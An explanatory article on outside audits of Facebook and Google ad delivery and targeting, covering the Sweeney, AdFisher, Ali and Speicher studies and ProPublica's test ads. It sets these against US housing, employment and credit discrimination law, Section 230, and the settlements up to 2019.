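# Audits of Facebook and Google ad delivery and the regulation of discriminatory advertising

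## How online ads reach people and what discrimination law forbids

Facebook and Google choose which ads each user sees. Who sees an ad matters more for jobs, housing, credit and education than for most products, because someone who never hears of an opening will probably not apply for it, and because US law has for decades restricted how employers and landlords advertise. Since 2013 researchers and journalists have tested whether the two platforms show such ads unequally by race, sex or age. Lawsuits, settlements and new rules have followed in the United States, and later in Europe.

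Much of the argument depends on which choices the advertiser made and which the platform made. The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called *ad targeting*, and the platform then chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called *ad delivery*. An ad targeted at everyone can therefore still be shown mostly to men.

### From a job ad to a screen

Suppose a trucking company wants to hire drivers in Ohio and buys an ad on Facebook. It writes a headline and a few lines of text, adds a photograph of a truck and links to its application page. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), a study of Facebook's delivery system, describes what such a company has to decide next.

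It has to choose an audience. Facebook lets advertisers pick people by location, age, gender, profile information and past activity, and at the time of the study it offered more than 1,000 defined attributes plus hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. The company could also upload a list of past applicants, or ask for a lookalike audience, which the platform builds from people who resemble that list. (Under a 2019 settlement Facebook withdrew several of these options, age and gender among them, for job, housing and credit ads.)

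The advertiser then sets an objective and a budget. The objective can be as many impressions as possible (an impression is one showing of an ad to one user), clicks, or some later step such as a purchase, and the platform looks for different people depending on the objective. The budget might be $20 a day, perhaps with a cap on any single bid. Facebook places bids on the advertiser's behalf within those limits. Facebook's *Bidding*, a documentation page for software developers, lists bid strategy, optimization goal and budget as the main inputs. It adds that the auction works the same way for ads created by software as for ads made with the ordinary tools, so a researcher who buys ads through a program competes on the same terms as any other advertiser.

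Once the ad passes review, delivery begins. Each time a user in the targeted audience opens the app and a slot comes free, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user. The company says in The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* that this happens billions of times a day. The platform shows the winning ad, records whether the user clicked, and uses that record in its predictions for later auctions. The trucking company can watch a running report of impressions, clicks and reach (the number of different people who saw the ad at least once). The report breaks these down by age, gender and region, but not by race.

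### How a lower bid wins

The highest bid does not always win. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a marketing vendor's guide, gives the rule in its simplest form:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, here a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given person is to click. Multiplying the two gives the amount the advertiser can expect to pay for one impression. The platform then adds a separate score for the ad's quality, and the ad with the highest total gets the slot.

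Suppose a slot opens for a user named Maria, and just two ads compete for it. All the numbers are invented.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking job | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Shoe shop | $1.20 | 3% | 3.6¢ | 0.5¢ | 4.1¢ |

The shoe shop wins although it bid 80 cents less. The trucking company would have to bid more than $3.60 a click to reach Maria. If a slot then opens for Daniel, and the platform predicts a 4% chance that he clicks on the job ad and a 1% chance that he clicks on the shoe ad, the totals become 8.5¢ and 1.7¢, and the job ad wins with the same bid as before. If the predictions for women tend to look like Maria's and those for men like Daniel's, the job ad will go mostly to men even though the company addressed it to everyone.

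The real system is more complicated. According to Ali and colleagues, platforms sometimes skip an advertiser whose ad the user has just seen, and they spread a budget over the day, but they document neither practice well. Facebook's definitions of the terms have also changed. In 2019 it defined the action rate by how users in general respond to an ad, and put the individual's likely interest under "ad quality and relevance". The newer account in The Keyword puts the individual's likelihood of engaging in the middle term, as in the table above. The difference matters little here, because in both versions a prediction about one person can outweigh the bid. Google ranks display ads in a similar way, using bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. Meta's later Variance Reduction System adjusts the bid under a 2022 settlement with the US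 government.

### Three sources of unequal exposure

Targeting is the most visible of the steps that determine who sees an ad. If an employer restricts an ad to men under 40, anyone with access to the campaign settings can see the restriction. The employer can get much the same result less openly by choosing interests or neighbourhoods that correlate with sex or race.

Competition for costly users can skew an ad's audience even when the platform predicts the same click rate for men and women. Suppose equal click rates give a job ad a total value of 3¢ for every user. If retailers bid heavily for women, the best rival ad might be worth 4¢ when the user is a woman and 2¢ when the user is a man, so the job ad is shown only to men. A larger budget leaves room for higher bids, so an employer with little money is more likely to miss the expensive group. Ali and colleagues tested this directly and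 found that changing the daily budget alone changed the share of men in the audience.

The platform treated Maria and Daniel differently because of its prediction of how relevant the ad was to each of them. That prediction can have two origins. The platform may have observed in the ad's first hours that men clicked more, or it may have classified the text and photograph before anyone clicked, based on similar older ads. The origin matters for blame because the platform is following users' responses to this ad in the first case and acting on a generalization about who likes trucks in the second. The two also influence each other, because when the platform shows an ad mainly to men, it collects most of its new evidence from men.

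All three can operate at once, and an outsider sees only the final audience. Researchers use the term *skew* for a difference between the demographic make-up of the people who saw an ad and a stated baseline. The choice of baseline affects the result. An audience that is half women is not skewed relative to the general population, but it is skewed relative to a targeted audience that was 60% women.

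### The four federal statutes

US law regulates discriminatory advertising through four statutes rather than one general rule. The statutes differ in whom they protect and whom they bind.

| Statute | Field | Protected characteristics | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale and rental of housing, home loans | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Sellers, landlords, brokers, home lenders; for ads, anyone who makes or publishes them or causes this |
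| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions, joint training committees |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employment | Age, for people 40 and over | Employers, employment agencies, unions |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Consumer and business credit | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Creditors |

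The Fair Housing Act has the widest rule on advertising. Its main provision, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" a housing ad that indicates a preference based on a protected characteristic, or to cause someone else to do so. A court opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse archive applied "cause" to landlords and brokers, and "print" and "publish" to newspapers. In *Advertising and Marketing*, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, also applies the ban to publishers. One HUD regulation, available at FindLaw, also covers choosing media or locations for an ad in a way that denies people information about housing because of a protected characteristic. HUD wrote it with newspapers and billboards in mind, but it comes closer than anything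 else under the four statutes to describing ad targeting.

The rule for job ads is narrower. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, bans discriminatory notices by employers, agencies, unions and training committees about their own hiring or referrals, but does not list publishers. The court in *United States v. Hunter*, on vLex, drew this contrast between the two laws, citing a congressional report that newspapers need not screen the job notices they print. Title VII therefore most easily covers a platform if it counts as an employment agency, which the Act defines as anyone who regularly undertakes to find workers for an employer or jobs for workers, whether paid for this or not. It is unsettled whether selling and delivering job ads meets this definition. If it does, the platform may not "fail or refuse to refer" anyone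 for work because of race or sex.

The ban on discriminatory job ads in the EEOC's *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* has almost the same form. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives examples of phrases that violate it, such as "age 25 to 35" and "recent college graduate". The Act does not prohibit favoring older workers over younger ones, so an ad may ask for people over 60, and a 30-year-old who never sees a job ad has no claim under the Act.

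The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no separate clause on advertising. Regulation B, which implements the Act, governs what lenders may say to the public and forbids them to discourage people from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed that rule in April 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule now covers statements of intent to discriminate but not encouraging statements directed at certain groups. A lender that encourages one group to apply and ignores another therefore faces less legal risk under the rule than before.

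### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and Section 230

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer sets its ad to "men only". Under Title VII, the characteristic need only be "a motivating factor", even if there were others, and business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. The plaintiff does not have to show hostility. So if a platform's model uses a person's sex to predict clicks, a plaintiff can argue that the platform treated her differently because of sex, and that its aim of earning more from clicks is no defence. The platform can reply that its model responds to behaviour, which is only correlated with sex. That dispute is hard to settle without seeing the model.

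Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The plaintiff can also win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress wrote this clause in 1991 without algorithms in mind, but a plaintiff who cannot say which part of an ad auction did the harm might rely on it. The age law offers weaker protection against disparate impact. It excuses differences based on "reasonable factors other than age". Title VII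 also protects "employees or applicants" from practices that limit their opportunities, while the matching clause in the age law mentions only employees, and people who never saw an ad are not even applicants.

The legal basis for disparate impact differs between employment, housing and credit, and the difference has begun to matter as federal agencies move away from the test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* expects the EEOC to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, but the test will survive in employment because Congress wrote it into the statute. In housing, the test rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision and a HUD regulation. HUD (2026) has proposed removing the regulation and leaving the question to the courts, but had not finalized the proposal as of August. In credit, the 2026 revision of Regulation B rejects disparate impact altogether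 from July 21, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. A service loses this protection for any information it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. The advertiser writes the job ad, which favours the platform, but the platform decides who sees it. Ali and colleagues thought their evidence of this might make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers. Platforms can respond that the services the law protects include tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Section 230 has exceptions for some laws, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, but it doesn't list civil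 rights law among them. Courts have since had to decide whether Section 230 covers ad delivery.

### What an outsider can test

Job seekers see only the ads in their own feeds, so they can't tell which ads other people were shown and are unlikely to complain about an ad they never saw. Employers see reports only on their own campaigns. Only the platform has the full record. Nearly everything the public knows about the subject therefore comes from black-box audits, which are tests run from outside the platform using only what an ordinary user or advertiser can do and see. An auditor can act as a user, by setting up accounts and recording the ads they receive, or as an advertiser, by buying ads and reading the delivery reports.

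If an auditor buys a single job ad and finds that 60% of its viewers were men, she learns little about why. More men may have been online that afternoon, or ads shown to women may have cost more that week. To reduce this uncertainty, she can run a pair of ads at the same time, with the same target audience, objective and budget, and change one feature, such as the photograph. Both ads face the same users and rival bids, so these influences should affect them about equally, and a difference in who sees the ads suggests that the photograph matters. She can also measure the effect of competition by keeping the ad constant and changing only the budget.

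Chance still has to be ruled out. Ali and colleagues used a standard test for two proportions:

$$Z = \frac{\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the shares of men among the people each ad reached, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p̂ is the share of men in both audiences together. The auditors counted a difference as significant when Z was at least 2.576, the threshold for 99% confidence. If one ad reaches 1,000 people of whom 56% are men, and its pair reaches 1,000 of whom 48% are men, Z is about 3.6 and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 people each, the same percentages give a Z of about 1.1, so the auditor can't rule out chance.

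If the truck photograph draws more men, it takes a further experiment, beyond the pair of ads, to determine whether the platform classified the image in advance or reacted to early clicks. Race is harder to measure than sex because the delivery reports omit it, so the auditor has to infer it from other information, such as location. The result also holds only for the ads she ran. Ali and colleagues cautioned that they could not say how job or housing ads in general reach people.

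Even a large, well-measured skew in an ad's audience does not settle whether anyone broke the law. The advertising bans concern ads that *indicate* a preference, and a neutrally worded ad that happens to reach mostly men may not indicate one. A plaintiff therefore has to argue that the selection of viewers is itself the preference, or rely on another part of the statute. She also has to show that the statute covers the kind of defendant she is suing. If she relies on disparate impact, the defendant may still justify the practice. Under Title VII, no employer or agency has to give a group preferential treatment merely because the group's numbers are out of balance with the available workforce. If far more men than women in Ohio hold the licence that the trucking job requires, a mostly male audience may also partly reflect who is qualified, and the platform can offer that explanation unless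 the audit rules it out.

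## The first audits of Google's ads, 2013 to 2018

In 2012 a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" returned an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records such as addresses and criminal histories, had paid for the ad, but its database showed no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Jill returned Instant Checkmate ads that did not mention arrest, even though the database held arrest records under all three names. Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, investigated whether this was a pattern.

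### Names and arrest ads

Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) used 63 first names associated with Black or white people, such as DeShawn, Darnell and Ebony for Black people and Geoffrey, Jill and Emma for white people. She took most of them from two earlier studies of birth records in Massachusetts and California. Instant Checkmate had bid on first and last names together, so she also needed the full names of real people. She collected 2,184, finding professionals by searching for a first name plus a degree ("Ebony PhD") and others through PeekYou, a site that compiles people's social media accounts and blogs. She checked the names against photographs where she could find them, and 88% of the pictures for Black-associated names showed Black people, while 96% of those for white-associated names showed white people.

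Between September 24 and October 23, 2012, she searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site where Google placed ads, and cleared the browser's cookies each time. Several companies advertised public records in response. On Reuters.com, only Instant Checkmate's ads used the word "arrest", so she compared their wording.

| Site | Names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
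|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-associated | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White-associated | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-associated | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google.com | White-associated | 66 | 53 | 80% |

She used a chi-square test, which compares each observed count O with the count E that one would expect if the race associated with a name made no difference:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

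On Reuters.com, 53% of all the Instant Checkmate ads suggested an arrest. If the rate had been the same for Black-associated and white-associated names, about 260 of the 488 ads for Black-associated names would have suggested an arrest, but 291 did. The chi-squared statistic for this difference is 14.32, and a value that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. For Google.com the statistic was 7.71, which would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

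The test treats every ad as an independent observation, which is doubtful. Instant Checkmate's ads for 47 people called Dustin may well have shared bids and texts, and 81% of them suggested an arrest although Dustin is a white-associated name, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test implies. The test also covers only the wording of ads that appeared. On Google.com there was a bigger gap in whether an ad appeared at all, with 366 ads for 835 Black-associated names and 66 for 1,349 white-associated ones. People with white-associated names tended to have more of an online presence, which may explain some of this gap.

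In this study, race refers to the race of the person whose name is searched, not the person who sees the ad. Sweeney was concerned about harm to people such as a job applicant whose prospective employer looks her up. The study therefore does not measure skew in an ad's audience, whereas most later audits do.

### Who chose the words

An advertiser on Google supplied a search phrase, a bid and one or more ad texts. If there were several texts for a phrase, Google's system at first showed them equally often, then favoured whichever drew the most clicks. Sweeney saw two main possible explanations for her result. Instant Checkmate might have supplied arrest texts more often for Black-associated names, or it might have supplied the same texts for everyone and readers might have clicked on the arrest text more often when the name sounded Black.

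The second possibility requires only a small difference in how often readers click on each text. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2.2% of readers click on the arrest text beside "Darnell" and 2.0% on the neutral text, and that the rates are reversed for "Jill". A system that keeps shifting toward the text with more clicks will end up showing mostly arrest ads for Darnell and mostly neutral ads for Jill, even if nobody at either company thought about race. Sweeney also wondered whether Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery favoured texts it had already loaded, and whether several of these causes worked together.

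Her data fit all of these explanations. She had recorded the text that appeared, but not the texts that Instant Checkmate had supplied or how often readers had clicked on each. For 186 of the 228 names with an Instant Checkmate ad on both sites, the two ads were different, which suggests that Google's system often had several texts to choose from. Click feedback requires several texts, but their existence doesn't show that clicks caused the racial gap.

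Instant Checkmate's founders and their lawyer told Sweeney in December 2012 that the company gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, not first names. If that is true, click feedback is a more likely explanation. But last names also correlate with race, and Sweeney could not check the claim. The AI Incident Database (2013), an archive of reported harms from AI systems, includes both companies' public replies. Instant Checkmate wrote that it "has never engaged in racial profiling in Google AdWords", the service it used to buy the ads. Google also denied racial profiling and said that advertisers decide which keywords trigger their ads, which does not explain how Google's system chose among the texts.

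### An experiment with simulated browsers

Sweeney used existing names, and the people who had them could also differ in other ways. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) simulated their users in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, so they could randomize. Their tool, AdFisher, opened fresh copies of the Firefox browser with no history or cookies and changed a single entry on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit what Google had inferred about them.

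In the main experiment, in May 2014, AdFisher ran 1,000 browsers in blocks of ten. It randomly set the gender to female for half of each block and male for the other half, sent all the browsers to the same 100 employment sites, and then collected the text ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website. The researchers used 900 of the browsers to train a classifier to predict a browser's gender setting from its ads, rather than deciding in advance which ads to look for. On the other 100 browsers, the classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

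To test whether chance could explain this result, they used a permutation test. They shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the browsers within each block, recalculated the classifier's accuracy, and repeated this a million times. If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, many of the shuffles should match the 93% accuracy obtained with the real labels. Almost none did (p < 0.00005, after a correction for having run five gender experiments). The test avoids the weakness in Sweeney's statistics because it does not assume that ads are independent of one another.

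The two ads that best identified the male browsers promoted jobs paying "$200k+" and came from the Barrett Group, a career coaching service for executives. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female ones. The more common ad reached 402 male browsers and 60 female ones. The ads that best identified the female browsers were for a general job-listing service and a car dealer.

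The other four gender experiments found no significant difference.

| Month (2014) | Sites visited first | Ads collected on | Classifier accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Employment sites | Times of India | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May | None | Times of India | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | Employment sites | Times of India | 55% | 0.20 |
| July | Employment sites | The Guardian | 57% | 0.12 |
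| July | Employment sites and the ten most popular US sites | Times of India | 56% | 0.14 |

When Datta and colleagues repeated the May set-up in July, the coaching ads fell from 2,170 impressions to 48. All 48 went to male browsers, but they were too few for the classifier to reach significance. The original finding is solid for one advertiser during one 45-hour run. It is weak evidence of how often women miss job ads on Google, and the researchers did not claim that it applied to ordinary users.

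### What random assignment leaves open

The experiment shows that changing the gender setting changed the ads, because AdFisher assigned the setting at random and the browsers otherwise did the same things. A comparison of ads shown to real men and women could not have ruled out browsing as the cause, since men and women visit different sites.

"The system" that responded to the gender setting includes advertisers as well as Google's software. The Barrett Group may have asked for men, other advertisers may have outbid it for women, or Google's model may have predicted more clicks from men. In any of these cases, a browser set to "male" would receive more coaching ads, and the experimenters had no access to the campaign settings, bids or predictions. In MarTech's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds Gender Discrimination In Ads Shown On Google*, Google said that advertisers "can choose to target the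 audience they want to reach" and that users could consult notices explaining their ads. Google did not say who had made the choice in this case.

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) re-examined the possible causes with two legal scholars in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*. An advertiser could certainly have been responsible. Google barred advertisers from using "sensitive information", including race, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let them target by gender. (It began to restrict gender targeting for job, housing and credit ads in 2020.) When the team bought job ads that openly targeted one gender, Google's review did not stop them. A housing ad that the team aimed at interests more common among men received over 23,000 impressions in about a day, 75% of them among men.

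The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and said it had looked for people over 45 with high pay and executive experience, who are more often men. That could explain a mostly male audience among real users, but it doesn't easily explain this experiment. All the browsers had behaved identically, so only the gender setting could have led Google to infer a different age, income or career for half of them. If a correlation between gender and seniority caused the difference, Google's system must have learned it from real people and applied it to the browsers.

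Google raised the possibility that other advertisers had bid more for women. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found this effect in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a field test of an ad for careers in science and technology. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because younger women cost more to reach. This result makes Google's suggestion plausible but is not evidence about the auctions that the Barrett Group entered. In their 2019 study of Facebook, Ali and colleagues removed part of this uncertainty by buying the ads themselves.

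### Who would be liable

*Discrimination in Online Advertising* concludes from the facts of the AdFisher experiment that nobody appears to have broken the law. Title VII's ban on discriminatory job ads probably does not apply to the Barrett Group, which coaches executives and does not seem to promise them jobs, or to Google, which is unlikely to count as an employment agency. Some states, including California and New York, also prohibit aiding or abetting job discrimination, and those laws might apply to Google if a covered employer used its tools to target by gender. The paper also says that an over-45 criterion breaks the federal age discrimination law, but this looks mistaken, since that law allows employers to favour older workers.

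The Fair Housing Act's advertising ban applies to anyone, so the authors also considered what would happen if a housing ad reached its audience in the same way. Whether Section 230 would protect Google then depends on the cause:

- If the advertiser selected men, Google supplied a neutral tool and keeps its immunity.
- If the advertiser selected keywords that correlate with gender, Google is probably still protected, though less clearly so when it uses those keywords to decide who sees the ad.
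- If Google's model steered the ad toward men by itself, Google contributed materially to what makes the ad unlawful and loses its immunity.
- If rivals outbid the advertiser for women, Google is equally exposed, because advertisers only name a price and Google decides who sees the ad.

The last of these is the most open to dispute, because the prices come from third parties and Google could argue that an auction that treats all bids alike is also a neutral tool.

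It is also unclear whether showing a neutral ad mostly to men "indicates" a preference. Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand an ad, and a man who sees the coaching ad can't tell that women rarely do. The paper compares this to newspapers' old "help wanted" columns for men and women, which were unlawful even when the text of each ad was neutral. A woman could still read the men's column, so it would be strange to forbid that and allow a system that keeps the ad from her altogether. This argument fits the purpose of the law well but its wording less well, because every reader could see the column headings.

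It is unclear whether any regulator acted on either study. Spice (2015), in *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*, a Carnegie Mellon news release, reports that Anupam Datta hoped agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission would use AdFisher to spot abuses, but that he had no evidence Google was doing anything illegal. Employment regulators had little legal basis to act in either case. Title VII probably did not cover the companies behind the coaching ads, and Sweeney thought it would help someone named in an arrest ad only if that person had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad or the advertiser's information against them.

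## Facebook's tools for excluding groups and the 2019 civil rights settlement

The researchers who studied Google could see which ads appeared but not what the advertisers had asked for. Facebook's targeting options were easier to inspect, because anyone could see them by starting to buy an ad in its advertising portal. In 2016 they included a way to exclude people by "ethnic affinity".

### Housing ads that shut out minorities

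In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, tested this option for *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. They bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. The ad did not offer an actual home, so the test showed that the portal allowed such exclusions but did not show how landlords were using them.

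Facebook replied that an affinity was not a race. It did not ask members their race, but assigned the label based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. It also said that advertisers had legitimate reasons to exclude a group, such as running an English campaign without the Hispanic group to compare it with a Spanish one. Facebook changed its position in November. *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported that the company had promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter for housing, employment and credit ads. In February 2017 Facebook announced an automated system to enforce the promise. Advertisers in these fields who did not select by race would have to certify that they obeyed the law.

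ProPublica tested the system that November with dozens of rental ads. One was for an imaginary apartment and used the same settings as the 2016 ad. Others excluded mothers of high school children, Jews, Spanish speakers or people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad. The one that excluded people interested in Islam took 22 minutes, and the rest were approved within three minutes. The reporters never saw the certification screen. They also limited an ad to Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white, and Facebook approved that too.

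Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said that its system had flagged millions of other ads. A few dozen purchases can't show what share of unlawful ads got through, but a filter that worked even half the time would almost certainly have caught some of those purchased. HUD had begun examining Facebook's practices after the 2016 story but had closed its inquiry by then. About a week after the retest, Facebook "temporarily" removed the options for excluding ethnic groups.

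### Job ads limited by age

Facebook still let employers limit job ads by age. In December 2017 ProPublica and *The New York Times* identified dozens of large employers that had done so. Their evidence came from ads that readers had collected for a project on political advertising. Many of these ads carried a notice from Facebook explaining why the user was seeing them. Verizon had aimed an ad for financial analysts at people aged 25 to 36, and UPS had aimed one for package handlers at people aged 18 to 24. Amazon had limited some warehouse job ads to people aged 18 to 50. Unlike the reporters' own housing ads, these were for real vacancies. But the readers were volunteers, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the practice was.

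Amazon said it had corrected its ads, and the software company HubSpot called its 27-to-40 limit a mistake. Others, including UPS, Target and Facebook itself, said their age-targeted ads were part of a wider recruitment effort that reached all ages. Some employers compared the ads to those in magazines for teenagers or retired people, although anyone can buy such a magazine. Goldman Sachs, which had set an upper limit of 64, said that people 65 and over made up about a quarter of those who clicked on its untargeted ads but almost never applied for the job. The age discrimination law may accept this kind of cost argument as a reasonable factor, but the argument is weaker when an employer uses age itself as the filter.

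From January 2018 the labour union Communications Workers of America and several workers filed charges with the EEOC against 66 employers over ads like these. Fifty-six of the charges concerned age alone and ten concerned both age and sex. In July 2019 the EEOC ruled on seven of the charges. According to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*, the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that all seven employers had violated the age law: Capital One, Edward Jones, Enterprise Holdings, DriveTime, Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing. It also found reasonable cause to believe that the last three had violated Title VII by excluding women.

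After the EEOC's findings of reasonable cause, which were not judgments, the companies could settle or go to court, according to ProPublica's *Employers Used Facebook to Keep Women and Older Workers From Seeing Job Ads*. Edward Jones denied discriminating, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ad Bias Claims Would Be Tough to Prove, Lawyers Say* (2019) expected employers to have the advantage in litigation. The EEOC wrote in its letters that the employers had "used language which limited the age of individuals who could apply". An employer could answer that the setting limited only who saw one ad, and that anyone who found the job elsewhere was free to apply. Even so, the findings showed employers that the agency treated a setting in an ad portal much like words in a newspaper notice.

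### How proxies defeat a ban on named traits

Facebook's first response to the housing ads was to forbid one label, "ethnic affinity", in certain kinds of ad. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, investigated what an advertiser could still do without it. They proposed to judge an ad by the audience it selects rather than the options it uses, and measured the audience with a *representation ratio*:

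$$\text{representation ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group's members whom the ad targets}}{\text{share of everyone else whom the ad targets}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the group is treated like everyone else. The researchers suggested considering an ad discriminatory if the ratio is above 1.25 or below 0.8, thresholds that come from a rule of thumb in disparate impact cases. Both shares should count only people for whom the ad is relevant. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that these people had the same demographic make-up as the whole population.

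Researchers used North Carolina voter records, which state each voter's race, to upload lists of voters of a single race. They then recorded how many people on each list Facebook associated with each of its standard attributes. Black voters were about seven times as likely as others to have the "African American affinity" label, so Facebook's distinction between affinity and race made little practical difference. But they were also nearly five times as likely to have the label for online games, and only 0.35 times as likely to have the label for mountain biking. A landlord who aimed an ad at mountain bikers would exclude most Black users without choosing any attribute that mentions race.

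Some of the more specific, free-form interests had far more lopsided audiences.

| Interest | Group | Share of the interest's audience | Share of US Facebook users |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackNews.com | African American affinity | 89% | 16% |
| Nuestro Diario, a Guatemalan newspaper | Hispanic affinity | 98% | 16% |
| Hoa Hoc Tro, a Vietnamese magazine | Asian American affinity | 95% | 3.4% |
| Marie Claire | Women | 90% | 54% |

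Facebook's software suggested related interests, so advertisers did not have to think of the proxies themselves. For the travel site myGayTrip.com, one suggestion was the actor Matt Dallas. Men interested in men made up 19.4% of the audience for that interest, about 51 times their share of US users.

Using this proxy, the landlord would also lose most white users, because only 6% of people in the North Carolina data had the mountain biking label. An advertiser can avoid this problem by uploading a list of names. When Speicher and colleagues uploaded 10,000 Black voters' names and contact details, Facebook matched 63% of them to users who could receive ads, and 82.5% of those users had the African American affinity label. The upload contained no field for race, so a ban on racial targeting options would not have affected it.

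An advertiser could then expand the list with a lookalike audience. Facebook ranked all US users by their similarity to the 10,000 people on the list and offered the closest 2%, about 4.2 million. The African American affinity label was 5.5 times as common on the original list as among US users generally, and 5.2 times as common in the lookalike audience. The researchers did not advertise to any of these people, and they relied on Facebook's own labels and estimates of audience size. Their results show how much an advertiser could have skewed an audience, but they don't measure how many advertisers did so.

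### The agreement with Washington State

Washington State's attorney general opened an investigation after ProPublica's 2016 story. According to the Attorney General's Office, its investigators created 20 fake ads for restaurants, loans, insurance, jobs, apartments and other services, each excluding at least one ethnic minority. Facebook approved all 20. Facebook's targeting menu offered no way to exclude white people. After Facebook withdrew the ethnic options in November 2017, the investigators found that advertisers could still exclude people by sexual orientation, religion or veteran status.

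In July 2018 Facebook signed an agreement to remove such exclusion options within 90 days and to pay $90,000 in costs and fees. The agreement covered ads for housing, employment, credit, insurance and any business open to the public. It bound Facebook only in Washington, but the company said it would make the changes nationwide. According to WISH-TV's *Deal requires Facebook to end discriminatory ad targeting*, Facebook said it was already doing what the deal required, having announced in April that it had removed thousands of exclusion categories. The agreement still mattered because a court could enforce it and Facebook had already broken one public promise.

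The agreement left most of the methods that Speicher and colleagues had described in place. ProPublica's *Facebook Promises to Bar Advertisers From Targeting Ads by Race or Ethnicity* pointed out that the agreement covered only options that "on their face directly describe" a user as having a protected trait. An advertiser could no longer exclude "wheelchair users" or "Chinese people" but could still exclude people interested in "disability rights" or "Chinese literature". Employers could also still choose the age and gender of the people who saw their ads.

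### The March 2019 settlement

Five private legal actions against Facebook led to a much wider agreement in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by the two sides, lists the actions.

| Action | Filed | Brought by | Alleged discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Facebook, federal court | November 2016 | People of color | Race and national origin, in job, housing and credit ads |
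| Riddick v. Facebook, federal court | November 2016 | Individual users | Numerous traits, in various kinds of ad |
| Communications Workers of America v. Facebook, EEOC charge | January 2018 | The union and older workers | Age, in job ads |
| National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook, federal court | March 2018 | Four fair housing groups | Race, national origin, sex, disability and family status, in housing ads |
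| Spees v. Facebook, EEOC charge | September 2018 | Women and the union, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as counsel | Sex, in job ads |

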